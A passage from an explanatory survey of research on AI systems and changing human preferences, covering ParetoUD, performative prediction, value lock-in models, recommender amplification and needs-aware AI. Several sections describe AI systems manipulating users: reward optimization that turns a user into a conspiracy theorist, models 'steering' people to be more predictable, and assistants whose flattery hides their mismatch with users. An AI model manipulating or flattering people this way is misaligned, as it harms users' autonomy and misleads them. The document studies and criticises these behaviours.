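EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that the person would give the policy if they were in state θ. Each possible self compares the whole policy with inaction, and any of them can veto it. Among the policies that survive, the system must choose an efficient one, meaning that no other surviving policy is better for one self and at least as good for the rest. Each self compares only its own scores, so different selves don't have to share a scale.

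The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by walking away. Carroll and colleagues also connect it to a dispute about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As they recount it, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, replied that a nudge might pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, and suggested that people should approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his suggestion to long sequences of actions and to every self the person might become.

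In the paper's example of useful influence, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The present Taylor likes both careers equally. A Taylor who had become a cook would prefer cooking, and a Taylor who had become a teacher would prefer teaching, but all three think staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career but gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

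This permission is easily lost. A fourth possible Taylor, who has made peace with being stuck and now prefers it, would veto both careers. Similarly, the original Bob vetoes conspiracy content, and the tired Diana vetoes every nudge to exercise, no matter how much the energetic Diana would welcome it.

Selves who may never exist also have a veto, because the test covers every state that some policy could bring about. Suppose the system could show Bob a guide to spotting false claims, which he would enjoy. If he could also become a conspiracy theorist, that self might hate the guide, and its objection would be enough to rule the guide out, even if the system would never turn Bob into one. A designer could exclude selves that only manipulation would produce, but would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, a decision that ParetoUD was supposed to make unnecessary.

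Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the person will feel better. In the water example, ParetoUD recommends making Charlie anxious enough to aim for three units a day. His possible selves aim for two, three or four units, and each thinks drinking two is better than drinking one, so none of them objects. But Charlie now rates his situation at −5, whereas he would have rated it at −1 if the assistant had left him alone. The researchers mark this result as hard to assess. "No harm to any self" means only that each self, judging both outcomes by its own standard, prefers the policy to inaction.

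### Is there a true set of preferences?

Privileged reward would avoid the conflict between a person's selves if one of them were right. Carroll and colleagues connect this idea to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. An older philosophical theory defines the right judgement as that of an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm.

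A designer cannot ask such a person, because nobody is ever in that state. The designer could instead collect ordinary people's judgements and correct them for bias, but would then have to know which judgements are biased. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recounts a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows how hard this is. Someone who pursues her goals imperfectly can make the same choices as someone who consistently works against the opposite goals, so a learner cannot tell from behaviour alone which goals she has, even if it favours simpler explanations.

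Even if the designer chose θ* correctly, the assistant might not leave the person with those preferences. If the designer had decided that the ambitious Derek knew best, the assistant would still have turned him into the unhappy one.

### Philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers have mostly asked how a person should make her own decisions, while the AI researchers ask how a system should make them for her. Carroll and colleagues survey the philosophical work, beginning with Parfit's writing in the 1980s. Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate her life as a whole, from no particular point in time, and concluded that this is impossible in practice because every evaluation happens at some time. He also discussed a "present-aim theory", which says that a rational person acts on her current aims and gives her future aims no special weight. Carroll and colleagues see this as close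 to initial reward, at least if the system keeps updating to the person's current aims.

Parfit distinguished desires that a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them from desires without that condition. Maria's wish for fish curry tonight is conditional in this way, so it no longer counts tomorrow if she doesn't feel like curry then. Derek's ambition to be a poet seems not to be, since he wanted to be one whether or not it made him happy. That is some reason to keep counting the ambition when a bad mood puts him off it. It is much harder to believe that the ambition should outweigh years of settled dislike, but the initial-reward objective has no way to reduce its weight.

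Other philosophers doubt that a person can choose rationally at all when the choice will change her. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that a big decision, one that alters who someone is, also changes the basis on which she would judge it. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) develops this idea. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. If she relies on her present preferences, she is using standards she may soon abandon. She can't rely on her future preferences instead, because they depend on what she decides. An AI assistant asked to help her would have the same difficulty, and its advice could also tip the decision.

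Krister Bykvist objects to judging such decisions from the standpoint of any single moment. As Carroll and colleagues describe his view, a person should consider the people she could become and how each would evaluate the world they would then live in. This counts against making Derek a poet, because he would then dislike his life, but in favour of making Bob a conspiracy theorist, because he would then rate his situation highly. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bykvist's approach assumes future selves are trustworthy judges, which is doubtful when a system may have shaped them for its own benefit.

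### A weighted average of selves

In a 2019 book, Pettigrew argues that a person can choose rationally even when the choice will change her. He proposes that she take a weighted average of what her different selves value. For example, suppose Alice's past, present and future selves would score the two meals as follows.

| | Healthy meal | Fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Past Alice | 10 | 0 |
| Present Alice | 3 | 8 |
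| Future Alice | 7 | 4 |

If the past, present and future Alice count equally, the healthy meal averages 6.7 and the fast food 4.0. If the present Alice gets 70% of the weight, the future Alice 20% and the past Alice 10%, the healthy meal gets 4.5 and the fast food 6.4. The scores don't determine which weights are right. If the present Alice sets the weights, she can give herself nearly all of it, and the past Alice's request to be held to her diet then counts for almost nothing. If a developer sets them, the developer decides how much authority Alice has over her own dinner. A system could try to learn the weights from Alice, but it could presumably influence those too.

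The average also doesn't prevent the assistant from influencing the scores. If the past Alice gets 20% of the weight and the other two get 40% each, the healthy meal wins 6.0 to 4.8. But if the assistant could soothe her worries so thoroughly that the future Alice would give the fast food 9 instead of 4, the fast food would score 6.8, and soothing her would become the best plan.

Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward, though they note that it did not convince Paul. They see a problem with choosing weights for plans that have several stages. Suppose Alice always gives 70% of the weight to whichever self is making the decision. On Monday she rates the healthy meal 10 and the fast food 0, and she knows that on Friday she will rate them 3 and 8. When she plans Friday's dinner on Monday, the healthy meal scores 7.9 and the fast food 2.4. On Friday her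 Friday self gets the 70%, and the fast food wins by 5.6 to 5.1, so she abandons her plan even though she applied the same reasonable rule on both days.

They also doubt that weights and scores are separate. When the original Bob gives conspiracy content −100 even for times when he would enjoy it, he may already have taken his future self's enjoyment into account. Weighting the two selves afterwards would then count that enjoyment twice.

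### Economists and changing tastes

Economists face a version of this problem when a policy changes what people like, because they have to decide whether to use the old tastes or the new ones to judge if people are better off. According to Carroll and colleagues, John Harsanyi was the first economist to examine the question in depth, in 1953. He based welfare on what people say they prefer rather than on an external standard. To compare someone before and after a change of taste, he had to assume that the two sets of scores share a scale, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker made a similar assumption in 1971. Jon Elster later criticised this approach, emphasising the danger of paternalism and the difficulty of deciding whose perspective should count, which are also problems for Alice's assistant.

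Many economists avoided the question by denying that tastes change. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that nobody had ever explained any important behaviour by assuming different tastes. Some apparent changes in taste do have another explanation. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that the way a person discounts the future can lead her to reverse her plans without changing what she values.

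Suppose someone values money she will receive in d days at its amount divided by (1 + 0.2d). Offered £100 in ten days or £110 in eleven, she values them at £33.33 and £34.38 and plans to wait for the larger sum. When the tenth day comes, the £100 is worth its full amount to her and the £110 only £91.67, so she takes the £100. If she had discounted by a constant 5% a day, she would have valued the £110 at 4.5% more than the £100 on every day she considered the choice. Strotz proved that only this constant-rate, or exponential, discounting keeps plans consistent.

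Alice's request for fast food could be such a reversal. If so, she has wanted the same things all along, and an assistant that holds her to the diet would help her in the same way as a savings account with a withdrawal penalty. An assistant suits this role because, unlike Alice, it can commit to a plan, provided she cannot switch it off. But discounting cannot explain why Derek comes to dislike poetry or why Bob comes to like conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that discounting explains many of the choices economists study, but cite evidence that it does not explain people's choices more generally.

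### Does the comparison prove that there is no solution?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that a straightforward solution to the problem of changing preferences may not exist. Their examples show only that each of the eight objectives fails in some case. An objective outside that list, such as Pettigrew's weighted average, might not fail. In voting theory, Kenneth Arrow stated a few conditions that a fair method of combining rankings should meet and proved that no method can meet them all. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for changing preferences, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have done so.

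The case of Bob and Diana is a more general argument because it counts against any objective that ignores why a person changed. But it persuades only readers who agree that Bob and Diana should be treated differently.

The failures in the comparison also differ in seriousness. Optimizing final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while the worst that ParetoUD does to Diana is leave her on the sofa. The examples may also exaggerate how little ParetoUD allows. Most of them offer the system only one or two alternatives to inaction, so a single disagreement between selves can leave it with nothing to do. A real assistant could also do things that few of a person's possible selves would object to, such as booking a flight or fixing a spreadsheet. But a real person could have far more possible selves than the two in Bob's example, and any one of them could veto an action.

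To simplify, the researchers assume that the system knows every score a person could give and exactly how the person would change. A real system would have to estimate both, but the examples show that even with perfect estimates, it would still have to choose between the person's selves.

The researchers are nevertheless cautiously hopeful, because people manage without a theory. If a man gives up smoking and asks a friend for help, she will probably refuse him a cigarette at a party. If he says a month later that he has thought it over and wants to be left alone, she will probably stop. She may be wrong either time, but most people would find her conduct acceptable, which is a lower standard than optimal. Similarly, societies still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll also co-wrote, proposes that a general-purpose assistant should aim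 to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on, rather than try to match preferences that keep changing.

The comparison with friends has limits. In training, a system searches through thousands of ways of talking for the one that earns the most approval, which a friend doesn't do. A popular assistant could also make the same misjudgement with millions of people, while a friend influences only a few. But if Alice asked a friend to forget about the diet, the friend would want to know why, and an AI system could copy that. It would matter to the friend whether Alice's doctor had given her the all-clear or Alice had just had a miserable day at work. None of the eight formulas takes the reason into account.

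## Can a learner that keeps updating hold a stable target for a whole population?

A friend who helps Alice with her diet has only Alice to consider. A company with millions of users is more likely to retrain its model periodically on their recent behavior, to keep up as they change. Whether this gives the model a stable target depends on how much of the change the model itself causes.

### Retraining on people whom the model has changed

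*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, if a bank thinks a customer is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Recommendations can work the same way if people come to like what they are shown.

Let m be a model, and let D(m) be the data that people produce while the company uses it. A model m* is performatively stable if

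m* = argmin over m of E[loss(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m*)

When the data come from people living with m*, no other model fits the data better than m* does, so retraining returns m*.

Suppose Maria's delivery app estimates how many times a year its average customer wants lentil stew. Without the app, the answer would be 10. With it, the answer is 10 plus half the app's estimate, because the app promotes the stew more when the estimate is higher. The first estimate, from data collected before the launch, is 10. Customers then want the stew 10 + 5 = 15 times on average, so the company retrains the model, and the estimate becomes 15. That raises the average to 17.5, and further retraining raises it to 18.75 and so on towards 20. An estimate of 20 would be stable and accurate, because 10 + 20/2 = 20, but it is twice what customers would have wanted without the app.

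Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, which suits the stew example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the example ε is 0.5, and the distance to 20 halves each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5.

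If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The table shows what happens in the stew example when customers respond more strongly, or in the opposite direction because they are sick of seeing the dish.

| Change in the average per unit of the estimate | First four estimates | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Never |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
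| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Never |
| 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Never |

If the response is one for one or stronger, the estimate grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as the number of dinners in a year. An engineer would notice that growth. A response of 0.9 is arguably worse, because the estimate settles at ten times the original figure and everything then looks fine.

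Averaging over more data can fix some of these failures. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems. In the first row of the table, pooling each round with the one before would make the estimate settle at 5 instead of swinging between 10 and 0. It still would not settle at 10, because old data help the process settle but don't change where the stable point is.

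### An accurate model can hide its own influence

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at a stable point give no reason to doubt the model. The app would record an average of 20 if people had wanted the stew 20 times a year all along and the app had no influence, but also if they had wanted it twice a year and responded at a rate of 0.9. The company could tell these cases apart by using a different estimate for a while and watching the average, but it has no obvious reason to try when the model already fits.

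Looking for the model with the lowest error after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal, does not help either. They show how it differs from a stable model using a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In the app, suppose half the customers lean towards the stew and would choose it 70% of the time if predictions had no influence, while the other half lean away and would choose it 30% of the time. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the real figure moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts that the first group will choose the stew 75% of the time, and they do. The performatively optimal model predicts 83%, but they choose it only 77% of the time. Its predicted percentage is less accurate, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 rather than 0.188) because 77% is further from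 an even split, which makes individual choices easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for cases where a model lowers its error by making people more predictable, as the simulated news site described earlier did. Ordinary retraining changes people only as a side effect, but a company that optimises for low error after deployment rewards its system for changing them further when that makes them easier to predict.

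The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. If the app closed, its customers would immediately go back to wanting the stew 10 times a year. This assumption is doubtful for preferences, because users of X who switched off the algorithm kept the opinions it seems to have given them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which people respond gradually. Retraining still settles in some of these, which is reassuring for the engineers but shows only that the process stops changing.

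### Assistants that pull people towards their past

The app moves people somewhere new. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model the opposite case, in which every person has an assistant that has learned their past values and draws them back towards those values while the world changes. Three quantities describe each person:

- V, the values the person holds now
- M, the assistant's model of those values
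- E, the values that would suit the person's social environment best.

Each is a point in a space of many value dimensions, and E moves as society changes. For one person and one assistant, the equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

In the first equation, people move towards the assistant's picture of them at a rate α and towards the values their environment rewards at a rate w. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it is easier to think of α as the assistant's influence. In the second equation, the assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. The full simulations, with 1,000 people by default, add the influence of friends and some random wandering.

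Suppose that E moves in a straight line at speed v. Eventually the person and the assistant move at the same speed, each some way behind. For M to keep up, λ times the gap between the person and the assistant must equal v, so the gap is v/λ. The person needs a net push of v too. The environment pulls them forward with w times their lag, and the assistant pulls them back with α times the gap, so

w × lag − α × v/λ = v

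which gives

lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

The table shows the results for the paper's default values, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. The last column uses the same equations for the case where E jumps once and then stays constant.

| Influence (α) | Person's lag behind E | Gap between person and assistant | Steps to make up 90% of a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | About 45 |
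| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | About 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | About 290 |

At the strongest influence, the person is 120 steps behind the environment rather than 20. But the gap between the person and the assistant is 0.02 in every row, because its formula does not include α. A developer who checks only whether the assistant's model matches its user would see no warning, and neither would users. In the paper, people use an assistant less when it fits them badly, but with a gap of 0.02 they still use it more than 99% of the time.

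These lags are this large only when E moves steadily in one direction. In the simulations, E instead takes steps of the same length in random directions, which largely cancel out. With no influence from an assistant, and ignoring all other noise, a person would then lag by only about 0.006 on average, compared with 0.04 in the table. The mechanism therefore matters most for sustained changes, such as the shift from farming to industry that the researchers mention.

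### Shocks, faster updating and flattery

The researchers also simulated sudden shocks to the environment. After a shock of 0.8, people took longer to recover most of their former well-being when the assistant's influence was stronger. In a shorter run with a shock of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

They describe the second population as trapped, which is too strong for this model because they prove in an appendix that it always returns to equilibrium. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, and at α = 0.5 the equations for one person and one assistant give a recovery of nearly two-thirds by then. Recovery is slow rather than impossible, though the difference would matter little to the people affected if another shock arrived every 100 steps.

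The gap between person and assistant is even more misleading after a shock than during steady drift. The same equations show it widening to about 0.26 when α is 0.1 but only to about 0.11 when α is 0.5, because the more influential assistant keeps its user close. Monitoring the gap would make the population with α at 0.5 look better, even though it was recovering more slowly.

Faster updating reduces the steady lag. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts it from 0.24 to 0.08, because the assistant pulls people towards who they were very recently. In the simulations, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues caution that very rapid updates could make a real system oscillate. They also tried reducing α automatically whenever a person falls behind the environment. This worked after a shock, but if λ stayed low, the assistant's estimate remained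 near the old values and pulled the person back as soon as α recovered. The method also depends on E, which a real system would have to estimate from indirect signals.

The model represents flattery as s, the fraction of the mismatch between the assistant and its user that flattery hides. Suppose λ is only 0.01, so that the gap grows to 0.2. People who can judge the mismatch correctly use the assistant 82% of the time. If flattery hides nine-tenths of the mismatch (s = 0.9), they use it 98% of the time, and so leave more decisions to an assistant whose picture of them is out of date.

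So far E has moved by itself. When institutions also respond to what people value, slow people make for slow institutions. The speed of social change becomes

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where κ is how quickly institutions follow the average person. If κ is 0.05 and the other values are as before, change runs at half its original speed with no AI influence and at a seventh with α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. It also hides the problem from anyone who measures people against their surroundings. The lag at α = 0.5 is now 0.034 instead of 0.24, since the surroundings have slowed down as well.

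If every assistant mixes its user's values with a fixed set chosen by the developer, everyone drifts towards the developer's values. For example, two communities' circumstances might favour +1 and −1 on some question, while the developer chooses 0. If α is 0.1, w is 0.05, and the assistants give the user's and developer's values equal weight, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Their values are stable there, but half as far apart as their circumstances alone would have made them.

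### Who says which values are best?

The model depends heavily on E, a set of values that the environment makes best for each person, because falling behind is defined relative to E. If a society were sliding towards accepting torture, people whose assistants held them to their older values would also count as maladapted, and a stronger α would protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of harmful change that their model does not distinguish from progress. The equations produce the lag in either case, but calling it harmful requires a moral judgement about the direction of social change.

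A second assumption is that an assistant always pulls people towards their past. This nearly guarantees one of the paper's main results, that any fixed amount of influence leaves people worse off under steady drift. The assistant in the model has no information that its user lacks, and it always lags further behind the environment than the user does, so its influence cannot help. A real assistant might tell a retired man about a change in pension law before he would otherwise have heard of it. It might also push people towards views they had not held before, as the opinionated writing assistant did in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues.

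The researchers also did not estimate α, λ or w from any real population, and they assume that everybody has an assistant and that all the assistants work alike, so the table is not a forecast. They present the model as a quick way to find questions for more realistic studies, and it does that well. The constant gap of 0.02 is a good reason to measure more than the fit between assistants and users, whatever the true numbers are.

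### When beliefs come back as evidence

People can also lock each other into beliefs through a shared system, without any change in the world. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and consults an AI system, which combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, but it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. Their inflated confidence then goes into the next report, and they count it again.

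Let N − 1 be the number of people, a the weight the system gives each person's belief, and b the weight each person gives the system's report. The group settles on a false answer, with growing confidence, if

(N − 1) × a × b > 1

The left side measures how strongly earlier information is repeated. When it is below 1, each repetition counts for less than the last, and new measurements eventually correct early errors. When it is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. Similarly, the estimate in the retraining example settles only if each round passes on less change than it received. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the left side above 1. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. With the left side at 0.9, the groups approached the truth, and at 1.1, every group settled on a wrong answer.

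The low threshold is less alarming than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give a group less weight per member as it grows, so a system with millions of users does not automatically meet the condition. People also check facts, and AI systems learn some things from sources other than their users. In addition, the theorem concerns beliefs with a right answer. If a population comes to prefer lentils because everyone hears that everyone prefers lentils, there is no true value that measurements could recover, only the preference the population would have had otherwise.

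To see what might happen with opinions expressed in words, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people and the authority they consulted. The agents discussed four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the group converged near one end of the range of opinions. But the instructions told the agents how far to trust the authority, and the agents received no new evidence. Because one model played every part, the convergence may also reflect that model's biases.

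Qiu and colleagues' data on real people are more informative but less clear. The data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured the variety of those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then looked for sudden downturns in variety on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, on the theory that each version had learned from more recent users. They found a downturn on each of the three dates for which they had data.

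A drop on a particular date could have other causes, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the date, the language and how long each person had been using the site. Variety fell on all six measures after new versions arrived, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The drop on the measure the researchers had chosen as their main one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). They call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

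Even if the WildChat study's result were solid, it would describe what people type, which can differ from what they value. A woman who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may have found a better place to discuss it. Lock-in also requires both that variety shrinks across a group and that people become fixed in their views, and the first can happen without the second. The study is therefore a reason to run an experiment, but it is not evidence that populations are already locked in.

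### Preferences that feed on recommendations

Some feedback never settles. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a common kind of recommender that describes each user and each item with a list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists gives a score, and a positive score is a prediction that the user will like the item more often than not. The researchers assume that people come to like high-scoring items a little more than predicted and low-scoring items a little less.

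If the system expects someone to like a video 60% of the time, she actually likes it 66% of the time at the lowest sensitivity in the paper's simulations. When the system updates its prediction to 66%, the true figure rises to 73%, and after another update it reaches 78%. A video that starts at 40% falls to 34%, 27% and then 22%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the items, this process could stop only if the user were completely indifferent to everything, and that any slight liking or dislike moves her away from that point. They argue that recommenders of this type don't meet the conditions under which retraining settles.

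The simulations used invented items as well as films and songs from two real datasets. Scores moved towards the extremes, and recommendations narrowed to what the system had first predicted the user would like. But the researchers' formula produced the drift, and the real data supplied only people's starting tastes and the list of items.

That formula builds in much of the result. It ties a person's true preference to the system's prediction, with no separate taste to limit the change. In the stew example, the 10 is that separate taste, and the average cannot drift without limit unless the response is at least one for one. If the recommender wrongly predicts that a woman loves horror films, the formula makes her love them, whereas most people would presumably stop watching.

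The paper also reports an experiment on Facebook. The researchers identified people whose recommended videos had included more than 25% borderline nudity over a week, then cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for half of these people, with about 37,000 in each group. Over three weeks, that half saw less of this material, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is useful evidence that a platform can reduce repeated exposure without losing engagement, but not that earlier recommendations had changed what anyone liked. If anything, we might expect people who had come to love these videos to interact less when they saw fewer of them.

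The behaviour of real users is evidence against runaway amplification, at least for extreme material. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content in other ways, such as through other websites. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared how much different algorithms recommended items with content warnings, relative to each user's own history. Personalised algorithms amplified such items the least, and lists based on popularity or chance the most. The comparison covered only a single round of recommendations, so it provides little evidence about what happens after many rounds of retraining.

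### Should the system update faster or slower?

Kalimeris and colleagues found that slower updates reduced amplification in their simulations, because the system responded less quickly to each new taste and so strengthened it less. Tomašev and colleagues found that faster updates reduced lock-in. The results differ because the first paper assumes that the system exaggerates what people have just come to like, which slower updates limit, while the second assumes that it holds people to what they used to like, which slower updates make worse.

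A real assistant could slow change in some of a person's preferences and speed it up in others. It might keep suggesting the holidays a man enjoyed before his divorce, but turn his passing interest in cryptocurrency into a serious one. No single learning rate would suit both cases, and a designer would need to know which effect the assistant has on each kind of preference.

Experiments could establish that. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomise their chatbots' behaviour over long periods, and that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

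Such trials can still underestimate the influence on a population, because people who eat together affect each other's tastes. Suppose Maria's app withheld the promotion from some new customers, who still picked up a fifth of the change from their friends. They would want the stew 12 times a year rather than 10, so the company would estimate its influence as 8 extra times a year rather than 10.

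## Are needs a steadier target than preferences?

A delivery app that doubles how often its customers want lentil stew still can't change how much protein they need. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to learn what people need as well as what they prefer. A system that served needs would gain nothing by making people easier to please. It could also rely on old data for longer, because needs presumably change more slowly than tastes.

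### What counts as a need?

In everyday speech, people can need almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that an arsonist needs a match, but that this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The political theorist Brian Barry concluded that a need always serves some further goal, and that only the goal matters. The philosopher David Wiggins disagreed, arguing that some needs are "categorical", in that avoiding harm is already part of the word's meaning. For example, anyone who knows what a baby is understands why it needs a clean nappy.

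According to Wiggins's test, as Colton (2023) explains it in *To Have a Need*, a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. The sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C because there is no realistic future in which he escapes harm without it.

Other writers have tried to list what everyone needs. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough name two universal needs: physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. They argue that people in every culture need both in order to pursue any goal. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef lists nine: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He thought these needs stay nearly the same across cultures and centuries, while the satisfiers, the things people use to meet them,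 change.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan list three psychological needs in their self-determination theory: autonomy, competence and relatedness. They define autonomy as acting willingly, so a well-informed employee who hates her job might have autonomy in Doyal and Gough's sense but not in Deci and Ryan's. Deci and Ryan treat their list as an empirical claim. If it is right, people do worse when these needs go unmet, even if they say they don't care about them.

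If any of these lists is correct, it gives a learner a target that stays the same from year to year and persuasion cannot easily change. The learner would still have to keep observing people, because knowing that people need sleep in general is not enough to know whether someone needs it now.

A system with a list of needs could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by scoring both people on health and autonomy, even though their rewards have the same structure. Exercise improves Diana's health whether or not she feels like doing it, and misleading content makes Bob less able to make informed choices even if he comes to enjoy it. The system could not raise Bob's score merely by changing what he likes.

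But a system that targets needs would still have a reason to change what people want whenever the change served a need. The best plan for Diana might be to make her love running. This is better than making people easy to satisfy only if the system is right about what is good for them.

### Needs-aware AI

Watkins and Human (2022) argue in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* that AI developers too often settle for what people want at the moment, and that well-defined, measurable needs would be a better goal. In a companion paper, Human and Watkins (2022) describe a need as something intrinsically necessary for the wellbeing or functioning of a person, an organisation or a society. They call a system "needs-blind" if it ignores needs in its design and use, "needs-based" if it puts them at the centre, and "needs-aware" if it isn't needs-blind.

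Human and Watkins offer a research programme much more than a method. They call on researchers to agree on working definitions, build a community across disciplines and write needs into ethical guidelines. "We do not propose answers", they write. They leave open whether a program should represent a need as a constant, a variable, a function or a process, which a programmer would have to decide before writing much code. They come closest to a method when they suggest that developers look for correlations and also estimate whether something is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. For these estimates they refer to formulas by the computer scientist Judea Pearl but don't reproduce them.

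In a small experiment for a bachelor's thesis, *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, Biro (2026) gave two small Google language models a profile of an imaginary person. The profile scored the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five kinds of need, from physical needs to self-actualisation. The models then predicted which of six actions the person would choose in a dilemma. The profiles changed the predictions only modestly. Biro also supplied the needs, whereas a needs learner would have to discover them.

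### Why choices don't reveal needs

Suppose a retired man goes to the same café every morning. He might go for the breakfast, the heating or the company. If each of these needs would make him equally likely to go, his visits don't help a learner choose between the explanations. In Bayesian terms,

odds of company over heating after a visit = odds before × P(visit | company) / P(visit | heating)

and the last fraction is 1. A thousand visits leave the odds where they started.

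Some choices are more informative. If he stops going to the café in June, it is more likely that he went for the heating. But even a clear pattern shows only what he goes for, not whether he needs it. He might enjoy the company but do perfectly well without it, or hardly notice it but do worse once the café closes. Human and Watkins add that one satisfier can meet several needs and one need can have several satisfiers, so the learner cannot match each satisfier to a single need.

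The learner could ask the man what he needs, but Watkins and Human cite the philosopher Stephen McLeod, who questions whether people can know their own needs. The sailor couldn't have named vitamin C. So the learner requires evidence about outcomes, such as how the man sleeps, eats and looks after himself with and without the café.

A system that targets needs also has to keep relearning which satisfiers work. It can recommend a café, a choir or a phone call, but it never provides "relatedness" directly, and any of these satisfiers can stop working when a friend moves away. So even if needs are stable, much of what the system has to know about them changes.

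### The probability of necessity

Pearl's measure applies to someone who had a certain thing and turned out well. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the chance that he would not have turned out well without it:

PN = P(would not be well without x | had x and is well)

Nobody can observe the same man both with and without x, but a randomised experiment puts limits on PN. If p₁ is the share of people who do well with x and p₀ is the share who do well without it, then

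(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

except that PN can never be below 0 or above 1. If x never makes anyone worse off, PN equals the lower limit.

Suppose that on long voyages, 95 of every 100 sailors who get vitamin C stay healthy, compared with 5 of every 100 who get none. The vitamin's probability of necessity (PN) is then at least 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%. Now suppose a ship carries plenty of sauerkraut, so that 90 of every 100 sailors who get no lemons stay healthy. The PN of lemons on that ship is only between 5% and 11%.

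The score for lemons falls when a substitute comes on board, but the score for vitamin C does not. This difference suggests that a learner could separate needs from satisfiers by looking for what remains necessary as the available alternatives change.

Colton's main objection to Wiggins also concerns alternatives. Suppose you wake up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would save you. You could survive without any one of these if you had another, so by Wiggins's test you don't need any of them, only something that will keep you warm or take you to safety. Colton proposes instead, as a first approximation, that you need something if your life would go worse in a certain way without it than with it. By this test, you need the campfire if you won't get the clothes or the buggy. PN makes the same comparison and expresses it as a probability.

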